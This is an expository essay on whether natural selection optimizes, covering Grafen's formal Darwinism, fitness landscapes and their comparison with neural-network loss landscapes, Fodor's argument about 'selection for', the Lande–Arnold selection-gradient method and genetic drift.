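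Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, question the extension to social behaviour. They argue that the quantity individuals would be maximizing equals their fitness only if the effects of different individuals' traits simply add up. The effects don't add up in a prisoner's dilemma where defecting gains an animal two offspring if its partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) but only one if its partner defects (1 instead of 0). In such cases, they regard the comparison with a maximizing agent as formally correct but unattractive. They also claim that Grafen's results conflict with what inclusive fitness theory implies about evolutionarily stable strategies, which are strategies that no rare alternative can displace.

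Sarkar goes further in *Formal Darwinism* (2014), where he finds it implausible that selection maximizes anything closely related to fitness when fitness depends on how common a trait is.

In his reply, *The formal darwinism project in outline: response to commentaries* (2014), Grafen emphatically rejected every claim that he had made a substantive technical error. But he welcomed Okasha and Paternotte's suggestion that his project could provide axioms for the concept of fitness. Biologists disagree about how to define fitness, and we could require any definition to satisfy the links. Okasha and Paternotte point out that link 3 alone would narrow the choice a great deal, because any two quantities that satisfy it can differ only by a constant. This seems a better use for the links than defending maximization, since they don't show how often organisms come close to maximizing fitness.

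In *Should we ask for more than consistency of Darwinism with Mendelism?*, Grafen (2019) develops the project further by connecting it to the fundamental theorem, which he regards as Fisher's own version of Formal Darwinism. This gives the project a longer history but doesn't answer the objection about stable equilibria, because the fundamental theorem doesn't identify them either.

### Why the support has to be empirical

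Mutation might eventually remove the genetic obstacles that stop selection from producing the best organisms. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar, which makes several temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell equilibrium could be a temporary stop, which the population would leave if a mutation protected against malaria without causing anaemia. Hammerstein argued that the final stop will be a Nash equilibrium, where each organism does as well as it can given what the others do.

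This makes maximization by individuals more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. The right mutations have to occur, and the environment has to stay much the same while selection spreads them. Birch points out that theory alone can't establish whether either condition holds. A species that has recently moved into a new habitat may still be at a temporary stop. Grafen can't use Hammerstein's argument to defend his links, because Grafen's proofs assume no mutation.

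Birch therefore suggests reversing the usual argument. Selection maximizes fitness only under special conditions, so a trait that comes close to maximizing fitness is some evidence that those conditions held while it was evolving. We can then look for independent evidence about how the ancestors mated, how they inherited the trait and how stable their environment was.

Okasha reaches a similar conclusion in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. Wilson quotes him as writing that adaptationism "must ultimately be justified on empirical rather than theoretical grounds". So a biologist who thinks a cactus has the best spines available to it has to compare plants with different spines and see which leave the most offspring.

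## Using the landscape picture: fitness landscapes and loss landscapes

Biologists often picture natural selection as pushing a population uphill on a landscape where height stands for fitness. This makes it easy to think the population is heading for a summit. Writers on AI also compare the fitness landscape with the loss landscape of a neural network, where training moves downhill.

### Wright's diagram and the shifting balance

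The American geneticist Sewall Wright (not to be confused with the philosopher Larry Wright) presented the picture to general biologists in 1932. Dietrich and Skipper (2015), in *A Shifting Terrain*, say that he wanted to explain a difficult mathematical theory without the mathematics. He estimated that a species has about 10^1000 possible combinations of genes, and drew them as a contour map with a few peaks and valleys.

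Wright expected a hilly landscape because genes interact, so a gene that helps in one combination may do harm in another. The genes for leg length in the last section are an example. If a whole species has short legs, a mutation that lengthens only one pair lowers fitness from 0.9 to 0.5, and selection removes it. The species is stuck on the lower of two peaks, although the higher one, with all legs long and a fitness of 1, is only two mutations away.

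Wright's "shifting balance" theory was meant to explain how a species could get from one peak to another. It has three phases:

1. The species consists of small, partly isolated groups. Genetic drift, or chance in who reproduces, makes the alleles for long legs common in one group, although this lowers the group's fitness.
2. Selection takes over. With random mating and these fitnesses, once both alleles are above about 44% in the group, each is an advantage on average, and the group climbs the higher peak.
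3. The group now does better than the others, and its genes spread through the species.

Wright needed drift for the first phase because selection can't take a population downhill in order to reach a higher peak later. Pigliucci, in *Landscapes, Surfaces, and Morphospaces*, points out that selection would be teleological if it could. Selection sometimes lowers mean fitness, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but never for the sake of a later gain. So even in Wright's theory, the species doesn't reach the higher peak by aiming at it. Pigliucci also regards the shifting balance as theoretically unlikely and very hard to test.

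One of Wright's six smaller diagrams shows a large population following a peak that moves because the environment has changed. Fisher's work had persuaded Wright that this case mattered, and in 1944 he rated it and the shifting balance as far more favourable to evolution than the other four.

### Three surfaces with one name

Biologists have used the picture for at least three different things. Wright himself switched between the first two.

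| | What a point stands for | What the height stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Genotypes | One combination of genes | The fitness of an individual with that combination |
| Allele frequencies | A whole population | The population's mean fitness |
| Traits | Measurements such as tooth height | The fitness that goes with those measurements |

The leg example looks different on each. Over genotypes there are only four points, with heights of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and nothing between them. Over allele frequencies there is a smooth surface. If *p* is the share of long-leg alleles at the front-leg gene, *q* is their share at the hind-leg gene, and the alleles combine at random, mean fitness is

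*W̄* = *pq* + 0.9(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + 0.5[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

When both shares are 50%, this gives 0.725. But in the last section a population with those shares had a mean fitness of 0.95, because every animal's front and hind legs still matched. So allele frequencies alone don't determine the height. We also have to assume something about how the alleles combine.

The palaeontologist G. G. Simpson introduced the trait version in 1944, because he had fossils to work with, not genes. He used it to explain how some horses went from browsing on leaves to grazing on grass. On his account, each way of feeding had its own peak, and the peaks moved closer together as horses grew larger, until some populations could cross to the grazing peak. Pigliucci notes that the contours were entirely hypothetical.

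On a trait surface for legs, there would probably be a ridge wherever front and hind legs are equally long. A species could move along this ridge if mutations lengthened all its legs together slightly. The valley in the genotype version exists because the two mutations in the example are large and separate. To tell whether a population is trapped, we therefore need to know which mutations occur as well as the shape of the trait surface.

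### Metaphor or model

Wright's biographer, William Provine, objected in 1986 that the landscape diagram doesn't properly represent either of Wright's surfaces. Skipper and Dietrich (2015) summarize his argument in *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape*. Gene combinations have no natural order along an axis, so they can't produce the smooth hills that Wright drew. Allele frequencies can, but then each point represents a population, so the diagram can't show an individual's fitness. Wright replied in 1988 that Provine had mistaken a metaphor for a mathematical model.

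*The end of the adaptive landscape metaphor?* (Kaplan 2008) proposes dropping the picture. Kaplan argues that it has confused more than it has enlightened, and that biologists with modern computers can study the mathematical models directly. Skipper and Dietrich answer that computers still can't handle a realistic population, and that we shouldn't hold a metaphor to the standards of a model. They think biologists use the diagram well when they compare theories by asking which ones would get a population to the highest peak. *Assessing the fitness landscape revolution* (2008) adds that crossing between peaks isn't central to every question biologists have explored with landscapes.

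The defenders are right that the picture has led to useful research, but the test Skipper and Dietrich describe is strange because it counts against a theory if its populations get stuck, and real populations may well do so. Pigliucci thinks most species have stayed on a local peak until they went extinct. Wright's reply to Provine also has a drawback, since we can't infer anything from the landscape's shape if the landscape is only a metaphor.

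A landscape can be a model, though, if we have a list of genotypes, the fitness of each, and a rule for which ones are a single mutation apart. We can then calculate whether a population would get stuck.

### Ridges in many dimensions

Fisher told Wright in 1931 that a landscape with more dimensions should have fewer peaks. A point is a peak only if the ground falls away in every direction. Suppose each direction from a level spot is equally likely to go up or down, independently of the rest. With two directions, the chance that both go down is 1 in 4. With ten, the chance that all go down is 1 in 1,024, and with a hundred it is less than 1 in 10^30. Nearly all level spots would be saddle points, where some directions lead up and others down. Real directions aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

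In *A dynamical theory of speciation on holey adaptive landscapes*, Gavrilets argues that in many dimensions fit genotypes form connected networks that extend throughout the space of genotypes. In the simplest version, each genotype is randomly viable or not. Suppose 1% are viable. With 20 genes of two alleles each, a genotype has 20 neighbours that differ from it by one gene, and on average only 0.2 of them are viable. With 1,000 genes, about 10 neighbours are viable. Once the average number of viable neighbours is above roughly one, a population can drift a very long way through viable genotypes without crossing a valley.

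Gavrilets uses this to explain how species split. Suppose two populations start with genotype *ab*. One acquires *A* and the other acquires *B*, and both changes are harmless. But *A* and *B* don't work together, so hybrids die. The populations end up on opposite sides of a hole in the landscape without either ever losing fitness.

The networks depend on strong assumptions. Skipper and Dietrich point out that this model assigns fitnesses randomly and independently, and allows only the values 0 and 1. According to *Dynamic Landscapes* (2012), a major shortcoming is that it leaves out interactions between genotypes. Pigliucci goes too far when he concludes that peaks and valleys don't exist in such spaces, because the model rules out peaks of different heights by assuming that all viable genotypes are equally fit. Gavrilets himself still finds Wright's rugged landscape very useful for thinking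 about adaptation.

### Measured landscapes

In 1960 Lewontin and the biologist M. J. D. White calculated a landscape for real populations of the grasshopper *Moraba scurra*. According to Dietrich and Skipper, Lewontin and White estimated the survival of insects with different versions of two chromosomes, then computed mean fitness at 441 combinations of the versions' frequencies. The calculation put all the populations at saddle points, though selection should have moved them away. In 1972 another biologist recalculated the surface by a different method and found the populations on peaks.

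Experiments on microbes avoid some of this uncertainty, because researchers can make the genotypes they want to compare. Daniel Weinreich and colleagues (2006) studied five mutations in a bacterial enzyme that together increase resistance to an antibiotic about 100,000-fold. The mutations can occur in 120 different orders. The researchers measured the resistance of all 32 combinations and found that 102 of the orders include a step that doesn't increase it. Selection alone could therefore favor every step in at most 18 orders, and only a few of those were at all likely.

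Andrei Papkou, Andreas Wagner and colleagues (2023) mapped a much larger landscape. *Efficient Searches in Protein Sequence Space Through AI-Driven Iterative Learning* explains that they randomized nine DNA positions in the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, the enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Four possible bases at each position give 4⁹, or 262,144, genotypes. They exposed the bacteria to trimethoprim and estimated each genotype's fitness from how common it was afterwards. *How far can you go?* reports that only 17,774 genotypes, or 6.8%, were viable. The landscape had 514 peaks, but many uphill routes led to the highest ones, and which peak a population reached depended heavily on chance.

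So a landscape can be very rugged without trapping populations on low peaks. Other studies of the same enzyme give a mixed picture:

- *How far can you go?* describes work by D'Costa and colleagues, who found a single highest peak that evolution could reach from most starting points, although the mutations interacted a great deal.
- Tamer, Gaszek and colleagues (2019), in *High-Order Epistasis in Catalytic Power of Dihydrofolate Reductase*, found a rugged landscape under trimethoprim, which they attribute to interactions among several mutations at once.
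- Costanzo, Brown and Hartl (2011), in *Fitness Trade-Offs in the Evolution of Dihydrofolate Reductase and Drug Resistance*, put the malaria parasite's version of the gene into yeast. With the drug chlorcycloguanil there were several peaks, and some highly resistant variants were harder to reach than others.

More recently, *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* compared five measured landscapes. The three that cover variation at only three sites in the protein, including one for dihydrofolate reductase, had relatively few local peaks and an accessible highest peak. This is compatible with Papkou's result, since 514 peaks are only about 3% of the viable genotypes.

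How high a population climbs depends on its size as well as the shape of the landscape. In *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, simulated populations on eight measured landscapes generally climbed higher if they were larger, but on two of them an intermediate size did best. Some drift seems to help there, as Wright thought, even without the subdivided species he assumed.

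All these landscapes are small slices of the real one. Each genotype in Papkou's experiment has 27 neighbours, while an *E. coli* bacterium, with about 4.6 million bases, has nearly 14 million neighbours. A peak in a slice may not be a peak in the real landscape, because a mutation elsewhere in the genome might still increase fitness.

### The loss landscape of a neural network

A loss landscape assigns a loss to every setting of a network's parameters, or weights. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) treats the landscape as defined by the training data and the class of functions the network can represent. Nobody plots the whole landscape, but a computer can calculate the loss at any point.

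Suppose a tiny network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and multiplies its input by both. We want it to output 1 when the input is 1, so the loss is (*ab* − 1)². This landscape already has several features that researchers have studied in large networks:

- **A saddle point.** At *a* = *b* = 0 the loss is 1 and the slope is zero. The loss falls if both weights increase together, but rises if one increases and the other decreases.
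- **Solutions connected by a curve.** The loss is zero at (4, 0.25) and at (0.25, 4). Halfway along the straight line between them it is about 12.4, but it stays at zero along the curve *ab* = 1.
- **Solutions that aren't connected.** The loss is also zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). To get from one to the other, *a* has to pass through zero, where the loss is 1.

Adding weights can remove the last barrier. If the output is *ab* + *cd*, we can raise *cd* to 1 while lowering *ab* to 0. We can then change the sign of *a* while *b* is zero, and the sign of *b* while *a* is zero. Finally, we lower *cd* back to 0 while raising *ab* to 1. The output stays at 1 throughout. Gavrilets's ridges also depend on extra dimensions for a way around.

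Researchers long worried that training would get stuck in poor local minima. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddle points are a bigger obstacle in large networks, for much the same reason Fisher gave for the scarcity of peaks. Training can slow so much near a saddle point that it seems to have stopped. Hao Li and colleagues (2018) drew loss landscapes by plotting the loss along two random directions from a trained network. The plots were much smoother for networks with shortcuts between layers. But each plot shows only two of millions of directions, so it can mislead in the same way as Wright's map.

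Also in 2018, Felix Draxler and colleagues and Timur Garipov and colleagues independently found paths of low loss between separately trained networks. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) describes one method, in which researchers train two networks, draw a curve between their weights, and adjust the curve to reduce the average loss along it. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) explains that this was surprising because the loss is often high on the straight line between two solutions, so they had seemed to lie in separate valleys. It also gives an example of a network with more weights than it needs whose best solutions aren't all connected, which shows that spare weights don't guarantee a path.

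Later work has found simpler paths and more of them. *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* (2024) gives evidence that two straight segments can connect typical solutions in a large enough network. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) suggests that all the solutions found by the usual training method may lie in one connected region, though this is still a hypothesis. According to *Model Merging* (2026), many minima that look isolated aren't, but an early theoretical result supporting this doesn't extend to deep networks in general.

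Two networks with equally low loss may still work differently, so height on the loss landscape alone doesn't show which mechanism a network uses. One might recognize birds by their shape and another by the sky behind them. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) argues that if no straight path of low loss connects two networks, they rely on different mechanisms.

### Which inferences carry over

| | Fitness landscape | Loss landscape |
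|---|---|---|
| Height | Inferred from survival, growth or offspring | Computed from the weights and the data |
| Does it move? | Yes, when the environment or the population changes | Not if the data and the loss function stay fixed |
| What travels on it? | A population, spread over many points | Usually a single point |
| Slope | Sampled through mutation | Calculated, then followed |

The second row needs a qualification. Programmers usually calculate the slope from a small random batch of data, so it varies a little from step to step. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns from the results of its own actions, the data change as the network does. This is closer to evolution, where birds gain less from stealing as more of them steal.

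A population and a single point also move differently across a landscape. *Inferring protein fitness landscapes from laboratory evolution experiments* describes 15 rounds of mutation and selection on the mouse version of dihydrofolate reductase. The variants diverged increasingly from the original and from one another, although they covered only a small fraction of the possible sequences. On perfectly level ground, plain gradient descent stays where it is because the slope is zero, but a population keeps moving. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* reports that it tends to gather where genotypes have many viable neighbours. Its members are no fitter there, but more of their mutant offspring survive.

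A computer can work out the slope of a loss landscape, or how the loss would change with each of a million weights, in a single calculation. A population can follow the slope of a fitness landscape only by producing mutants, some of which reproduce more than others, and the mutations don't occur because they would help. Under idealized conditions with very small mutations, the average result can still resemble gradient descent.

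A few inferences apply to both fitness and loss landscapes. We shouldn't conclude from a three-dimensional picture that a system will get trapped. Mixing two good solutions can produce a bad one, as with Gavrilets's hybrids and the point halfway between two trained networks. A series of small steps can lead somewhere much better even if nothing represents the destination.

Training reduces the loss, but we can't infer from this that evolution reliably increases some quantity. To establish that for a population, we would have to specify its fitness landscape, show that the landscape stays fixed, and show that the population climbs it. Bacteria in a constant dose of an antibiotic may come close to meeting these conditions, so they can literally be climbing. Nobody has measured such a landscape for our own ancestors, and it would have changed whenever the people around them did.

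## Naming the property that was selected for

"Evolution optimized the finches for X" is uninformative until we know what X is. Selection usually changes many properties of a population at once. The finches that survived the 1977 drought had deeper beaks, but they also had longer beaks and heavier bodies. Any of these differences might have kept them alive, or might only have been correlated with one that did.

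### Sober's sorting toy

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, illustrated the problem in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a child's toy. A closed cylinder contains several discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. Inside are large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. If you shake the cylinder, only the green balls get all the way down.

The green balls reach the bottom because they are small, and their colour makes no difference. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness. A small red ball would also reach the bottom, and a large green one would stay at the top.

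Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, repeats his definition that there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Selection of a trait requires only that organisms with it do better on average than those without it. When hearts spread through a population, there was selection of both pumping and thumping noises, but selection for pumping only.

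A useless trait might spread in this way for two common genetic reasons. One gene may have several effects, so when a useful effect spreads, the others spread too. Or two genes may lie close together on a chromosome, so that offspring usually inherit both. A gene can then become common because its neighbour is useful, even if the gene itself does some harm.

"Optimized for long beaks" has to mean at least that there was selection for long beaks. Finding that beaks got longer, or even that long-beaked birds survived better, isn't enough to show this.

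### Fodor's argument

In *Against Darwinism* (2008), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argues that natural selection can't support this distinction. His main example is a frog that snaps at flies. Suppose that in the frog's pond, all the small dark specks in the air are flies, and all the flies are small dark specks. Frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at specks would then catch the same things, which raises the question of which kind of snapping there was selection for.

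Fodor's point depends on "selection for" being *intensional* (with an s), which means that swapping one description for another that fits the same things can make a true sentence false. There can be selection for smallness and not for greenness even when all the small balls are green. "Believes that" is intensional too, since someone can believe that Venus is the Morning Star without believing that it is the Evening Star, although these are the same planet. "Catches" is not intensional. If a frog catches flies, and the flies are the specks, then it catches specks.

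We can set out the argument like this:

1. To explain why organisms have a trait, the theory of natural selection has to say that there was selection for it.
2. "Selection for" distinguishes between properties even if they always occur together.
3. The difference between such properties lies in what would happen if they came apart, for instance if most of the specks in the pond were airgun pellets.
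4. Only two things could settle what would happen: the intentions of whoever does the selecting, or laws about which traits win.
5. Natural selection has no intentions.
6. There are no laws about which traits win.
7. So nothing makes it true that there was selection for one of the properties and not the other, and the theory can't explain why organisms have the traits they do.

A selector's intentions would determine which property was selected for. Fodor imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price, because that is what she has in mind. If she found that short-rooted zinnias sold better, she would breed those. Mother Nature could select for a property in the same way if she existed, but, as Fodor points out, she does not.

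Fodor rejects laws about which traits do better because the value of a trait depends so heavily on everything else. Being green helps an animal hide against a green background, but being hard to see may also make it harder to find a mate. Large animals can defend themselves against some predators but may find it harder to flee from others. Fodor doesn't think there is a law that large animals do better "all else being equal", with exceptions due to interference, because there is no more reason to accept that law than its opposite, and the world contains plenty of both large and small animals.

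Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded the argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They dispute the claim that selection explains why organisms have the traits they have. Both are atheists, and they don't deny that living things share ancestors.

### Causes already distinguish the properties

Most critics rejected the claim that only minds or laws could separate properties that occur together. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, points out that "selection for" is a causal phrase, and properties that occur together can differ in what they cause. The green balls get through the toy's holes because of their size, and this would be true even if nobody had designed the toy or looked inside it.

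Ned Block and Philip Kitcher argued in 2010 that if Fodor's reasoning were right, scientists in no field could tell causes from correlations. Godfrey-Smith also held that ordinary facts about causes are enough to settle which property was selected for. Sober regards Fodor's conclusion as a reason to reject his premises, since biologists have excellent evidence of selection for particular traits, such as DDT resistance in agricultural pests.

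Biologists can often separate the properties by experiment. If two genes always occur together in a wild population, biologists can disable one gene in some laboratory animals, the other gene in others, and both in a third group. If the animals do badly only when they lack the first gene, that gene was making the difference. The biologists are testing for a causal relation that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, including their own.

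Sober also thinks there are laws about selection for traits. For example, under the conditions Fisher assumed in his explanation of the sex ratio, a surplus of males leads to selection for producing daughters. This applies to any population that meets those conditions, including ones that have never existed. Fodor's examples look hopeless as laws because they leave out the environment. The gravitational force on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else with mass, but there are still laws of gravity.

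Sober answers the objection that Fisher's result is mathematics rather than a law of nature. If mathematical truths can be laws, he argues, then there are laws about selection. If they can't, then Fodor was wrong to say that only minds or laws can determine what would happen in situations that never arise, because Fisher's result does so without being a law.

This answer is good, but Fisher's result doesn't help with the frog. The relevant laws there are about digestion. Frogs would starve if the specks in their pond were pellets, because pellets contain nothing a frog can use. So we know what would happen if the properties did not occur together, without needing a law about which traits spread.

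### Fodor's rejoinders

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that they did not object to causes in general. If whisky with ice makes you tipsy, they said, you can find out which ingredient is responsible by drinking whisky without ice and then iced water without whisky. Fodor had also told earlier critics that experiments could distinguish selection for whiteness in polar bears from selection for matching the background. A white bear in an orange landscape, for example, would be white without matching its background. So there is a fact about which trait causes animals to leave more offspring. But Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini denied that natural selection can distinguish this trait from the ones that accompany it.

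But if a trait causes animals to leave more offspring than their rivals, there is selection for it by definition. Sober therefore rejects their demand for a mechanism that connects the trait's causal role to selection for it. The demand makes sense only if we think of selection as a judge who has to work out which traits deserve a reward. Fodor himself had told everyone else to give up this idea of selection as Mother Nature.

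Fodor had more trouble with the toy. In *Against Darwinism* he accepts that its structure makes it sort by one property and not another. Sober answers that this structure is neither a mind nor a law about selection, so Fodor has admitted a third possibility. Sober sees no reason why nature shouldn't contain similar mechanisms.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini try two other replies in their 2010 book. The first is that what a sieve selects for depends on its user, because a cook sieving flour wants the small particles and a prospector panning for gold wants the large ones. Sober agrees that somebody has to decide whether reaching the bottom counts as winning. But this decision only settles whether the toy selects for smallness or largeness, and the balls' colour is irrelevant either way. In natural selection, winning means surviving and reproducing, so nobody has to decide. The second reply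 is that the toy might equally be sorting by colour, since all and only the red balls stay on top. This contradicts their claim a page earlier that what the toy does to the balls is independent of their colour.

In a discussion with Sober the same year, Fodor denied that the book rules out selection for one of two traits that always occur together. He said its main thesis was the much weaker claim that there can't be a *theory* of selection for traits. He compared looking for such a theory to looking for a theory of getting rich. People get rich by inheriting money, working hard, robbing others or being lucky, and these have little in common beyond the result. He thought biologists should tell the history of each case instead. A historian can say that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because the mud prevented a cavalry charge, without believing in laws about mud and battles.

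Sober accepts that little can be said about what all cases of selection have in common. But he points out that biologists have theories of sex ratios, foraging and cooperation, each describing conditions under which some trait will be selected for. These theories fall between a single law for all traits and a separate story for each.

Fodor also claims that we can't use historical explanations to work out what would have happened otherwise. For example, small mammals may have outlasted the large dinosaurs because they were small or because they could tolerate a wider range of temperatures. He thinks the correct explanation depends on whether the mammals would have won without the meteor, and that we can tell a plausible story either way. He is right to warn that such stories are easy to make up, but a lack of evidence about the mammals doesn't show that there is no fact about what helped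 them survive.

Fodor is right that we can't infer "there was selection for this trait" from "organisms with this trait did well". He and Piattelli-Palmarini accuse Darwinists of relying on this inference, but Sober distinguished "selection of" from "selection for" to block it, and biologists have a standard method for working out which trait was selected for.

### The Lande–Arnold calculation

*The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold 1983) shows how to estimate direct selection on several correlated traits at once. The method needs measurements of each individual's traits and a record of its survival or number of offspring. It doesn't need genetic data, because it measures selection within a generation, separately from inheritance.

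Biologists measure selection with two quantities. The *selection differential* is how far selection shifts the average of a trait, for example the average beak depth of the survivors of a drought minus the population's average before it. The *selection gradient* measures direct selection on a trait as the change in an individual's fitness, relative to the population's average, when the trait increases by one unit and the other measured traits stay the same.

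Suppose we measure beak depth and beak length in a population of finches, and scale both so that their variance is 1. Their correlation is 0.8. After a drought, average depth among the survivors is 0.5 higher than before, and average length is 0.4 higher. Write β_D and β_L for direct selection on depth and length. Each shift is the sum of direct selection on that trait and whatever the other trait passes on through the correlation:

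0.5 = β_D + 0.8β_L

0.4 = 0.8β_D + β_L

Multiplying the equation for depth by 0.8 gives 0.4 = 0.8β_D + 0.64β_L. If we subtract this from the equation for length, we get 0 = 0.36β_L, so β_L is 0 and β_D is 0.5. Longer beaks didn't help at all. Length increased only because birds with deep beaks also tended to have long ones, so there was selection for depth but only selection of length.

A trait can even increase while selection acts directly against it. If average length had risen by only 0.3, β_L would be about −0.28 and β_D about 0.72. Among birds with equally deep beaks, those with shorter beaks would then have survived better, even though average beak length rose.

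The real finches resemble the example. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* explains that every trait researchers measured in the 1977 drought increased substantially. The selection gradients showed direct selection mainly for heavier birds and deeper beaks, with no evidence of direct selection on beak length. Other evidence that birds with deeper beaks could crack larger seeds makes it much easier to believe that depth itself was the cause.

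That extra evidence matters because the calculation can only compare measured traits. Sztepanacz and Houle, in *Regularized regression can improve estimates of multivariate selection* (2024), give a simulated example in which two traits have a correlation of 0.7 and true effects of 5 and −2. When they leave out the trait with the positive effect, the estimate for the other changes from negative to slightly positive.

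The missing factor may not be a trait we would think of measuring. If male long-tailed widowbirds with longer tails get more mates, the reason may be that well-fed males both grow longer tails and court more vigorously. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, describes how Malte Andersson tested this in 1982 with the same method as the whisky-and-ice test. Andersson shortened some males' tails and lengthened others by cutting and gluing feathers, and found that longer tails did increase mating success.

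A trait can also have a gradient of zero even though it affects fitness. Suppose deeper beaks help finches only by giving them a stronger bite. If we include bite strength in the calculation, it will account for the whole benefit, and the gradient for depth will be zero. But depth wasn't merely carried along, as length was, because it caused the stronger bite. Svensson points out that the standard method treats each trait as affecting fitness directly, so researchers need a different causal model if one trait affects fitness through another.

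### When the properties never separate

If depth and length were perfectly correlated, the calculation would have no unique answer. The two shifts would have to be equal, say 0.5 each, and both equations would become β_D + β_L = 0.5. Direct selection of 0.5 on depth and none on length would fit, but so would the reverse, or 3 on depth and −2.5 on length. The same problem arises for Fodor's frog, with flies and specks in place of depth and length.

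The calculation becomes unreliable before the correlation reaches 1. In this table, average depth always rises by 0.5:

| Correlation | Rise in average length | Direct selection on depth | Direct selection on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.410 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.505 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.500 | Any value | 0.50 minus that value |

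An error of 0.01 in one measurement hardly matters when depth and length have a correlation of 0.8, but at 0.99 the same error shifts all the estimated direct selection from depth to length.

Correlations this troublesome occur in real data, including human data. Sztepanacz and Houle examined a 2018 study of selection on 25 traits in about 159,000 men and 31 traits in about 218,000 women. They calculated that correlations between traits increased the variance of the selection estimates by a factor of 123 on average and 1,944 at most. So even with a very large sample, it can be hard to tell which human trait selection is acting on.

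Sztepanacz and Houle recommend methods that shrink the estimates towards zero, which can estimate the overall strength and direction of selection more accurately. One of these methods, ridge regression, also gives a unique answer when two traits are perfectly correlated. In the finch example, it would give depth and length about 0.25 each. But the split is equal because the method penalizes large estimates, and the finch data provide no evidence for it.

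There can still be a fact about which trait mattered, even if beak depth and length always varied together in a wild population. A biologist might discover it by filing down some birds' beaks to change one trait without the other. Nobody can do this with an extinct population, so we may never know which trait there was selection for, although one of them may well account for all the differences in survival and reproduction.

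The frog is different, because we know how snapping helps it. Its eyes and brain respond to small dark specks, which leads it to catch flies, and the flies nourish it. Each step contributed to the frogs' success, so "selection for snapping at specks" and "selection for catching flies" describe different parts of the same process. Philosophers who agree about the biology still disagree about which part to name. Neander thinks the frog's visual system is for detecting small dark moving things, while Millikan thinks it is for detecting frog food.

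Dennett doubted that such questions always have an answer. In a 1987 essay, he imagined zookeepers rescuing the last few frogs of a fly-eating species and flicking food pellets past them. The frogs snap at the pellets and thrive, and eventually only their descendants are left, none of which has ever seen a fly. At some point it becomes natural to say that the frogs' eyes are for detecting pellets, but Dennett thought there was no exact moment when this becomes true, and no hidden fact that would settle it.

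This seems right, and it does little harm to explanations of the past, since we can describe the whole chain without choosing a single link. It matters more when we predict what frogs will do somewhere new. If we inferred from "selection for catching flies" that frogs would ignore airgun pellets, we would probably be wrong. In a pond where every speck was a fly, a frog that could tell flies from pellets would have had no advantage over one that couldn't.

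## Ruling out drift, mutation bias and developmental constraint

The green balls in Sober's toy reach the bottom because they are small, so their useless colour spreads along with a useful trait. A trait can also spread when neither it nor anything linked to it is useful. Luck may decide who reproduces (drift), one variant may arise much more often than its rivals (mutation bias), or embryos may have only a few ways to develop (developmental constraint). If any of these contributed to a trait, "evolution optimized the species for X" is an overstatement and may be false.

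### How often chance wins

Genetic drift alone can spread a useless variant through a whole population. Suppose a mutation appears in a population of *N* animals. Each animal has two copies of the gene, so the mutation starts as one copy among 2*N*. If it makes no difference to fitness, it is as likely as any other copy to be the ancestor of all the copies in the distant future. Its chance of fixation, meaning that it replaces every other version of the gene in the population, is therefore 1/(2*N*).

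In 1962 the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura published a formula for mutations that do make a difference. If one copy raises fitness by *s* and two copies raise it by 2*s*, the probability of fixation is about

*u* = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

Suppose *s* is 0.0001, so that animals with one copy leave 10,001 offspring for every 10,000 that others leave. In a population of 1,000, 4*Ns* is 0.4, and *u* is about 0.0002/0.33, or 0.0006. A neutral mutation's chance of fixation would be 0.0005, so the advantage makes fixation only about 1.2 times as likely. In a population of a million, 4*Ns* is 400 and the denominator is practically 1, so *u* is about 0.0002, which is 400 times the neutral chance of 0.0000005.

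| Population | Chance of fixation with an advantage of 0.0001, relative to a neutral mutation | The same with a disadvantage of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 40 | Practically 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | Practically 0 |

Even in the population of a million, the advantageous mutation disappears 4,999 times out of 5,000, because its few early carriers are likely, by chance, not to pass it on.

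The formula assumes that all the animals have similar prospects of reproducing. If a few of them have most of the offspring, drift is stronger, and the population behaves like a smaller one, whose size geneticists call the effective population size, *N*ₑ. Lecture slides from ICTS, a research centre in India, give 2*s* × *N*ₑ/*N* as the approximate chance of fixation when selection is stronger than drift. If our million animals had an effective population size of 100,000, the mutation's chance of fixation would drop from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000.

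Biologists can distinguish drift from selection by watching many copies of the same population, which tend to change in the same direction under selection and in different directions under drift. But this doesn't work well when selection is weak. If we start populations of 1,000 with our advantageous mutation at 50%, it will eventually take over in about 55% of them, compared with 50% for a neutral mutation. We would need nearly 800 populations for a good chance of detecting the difference.

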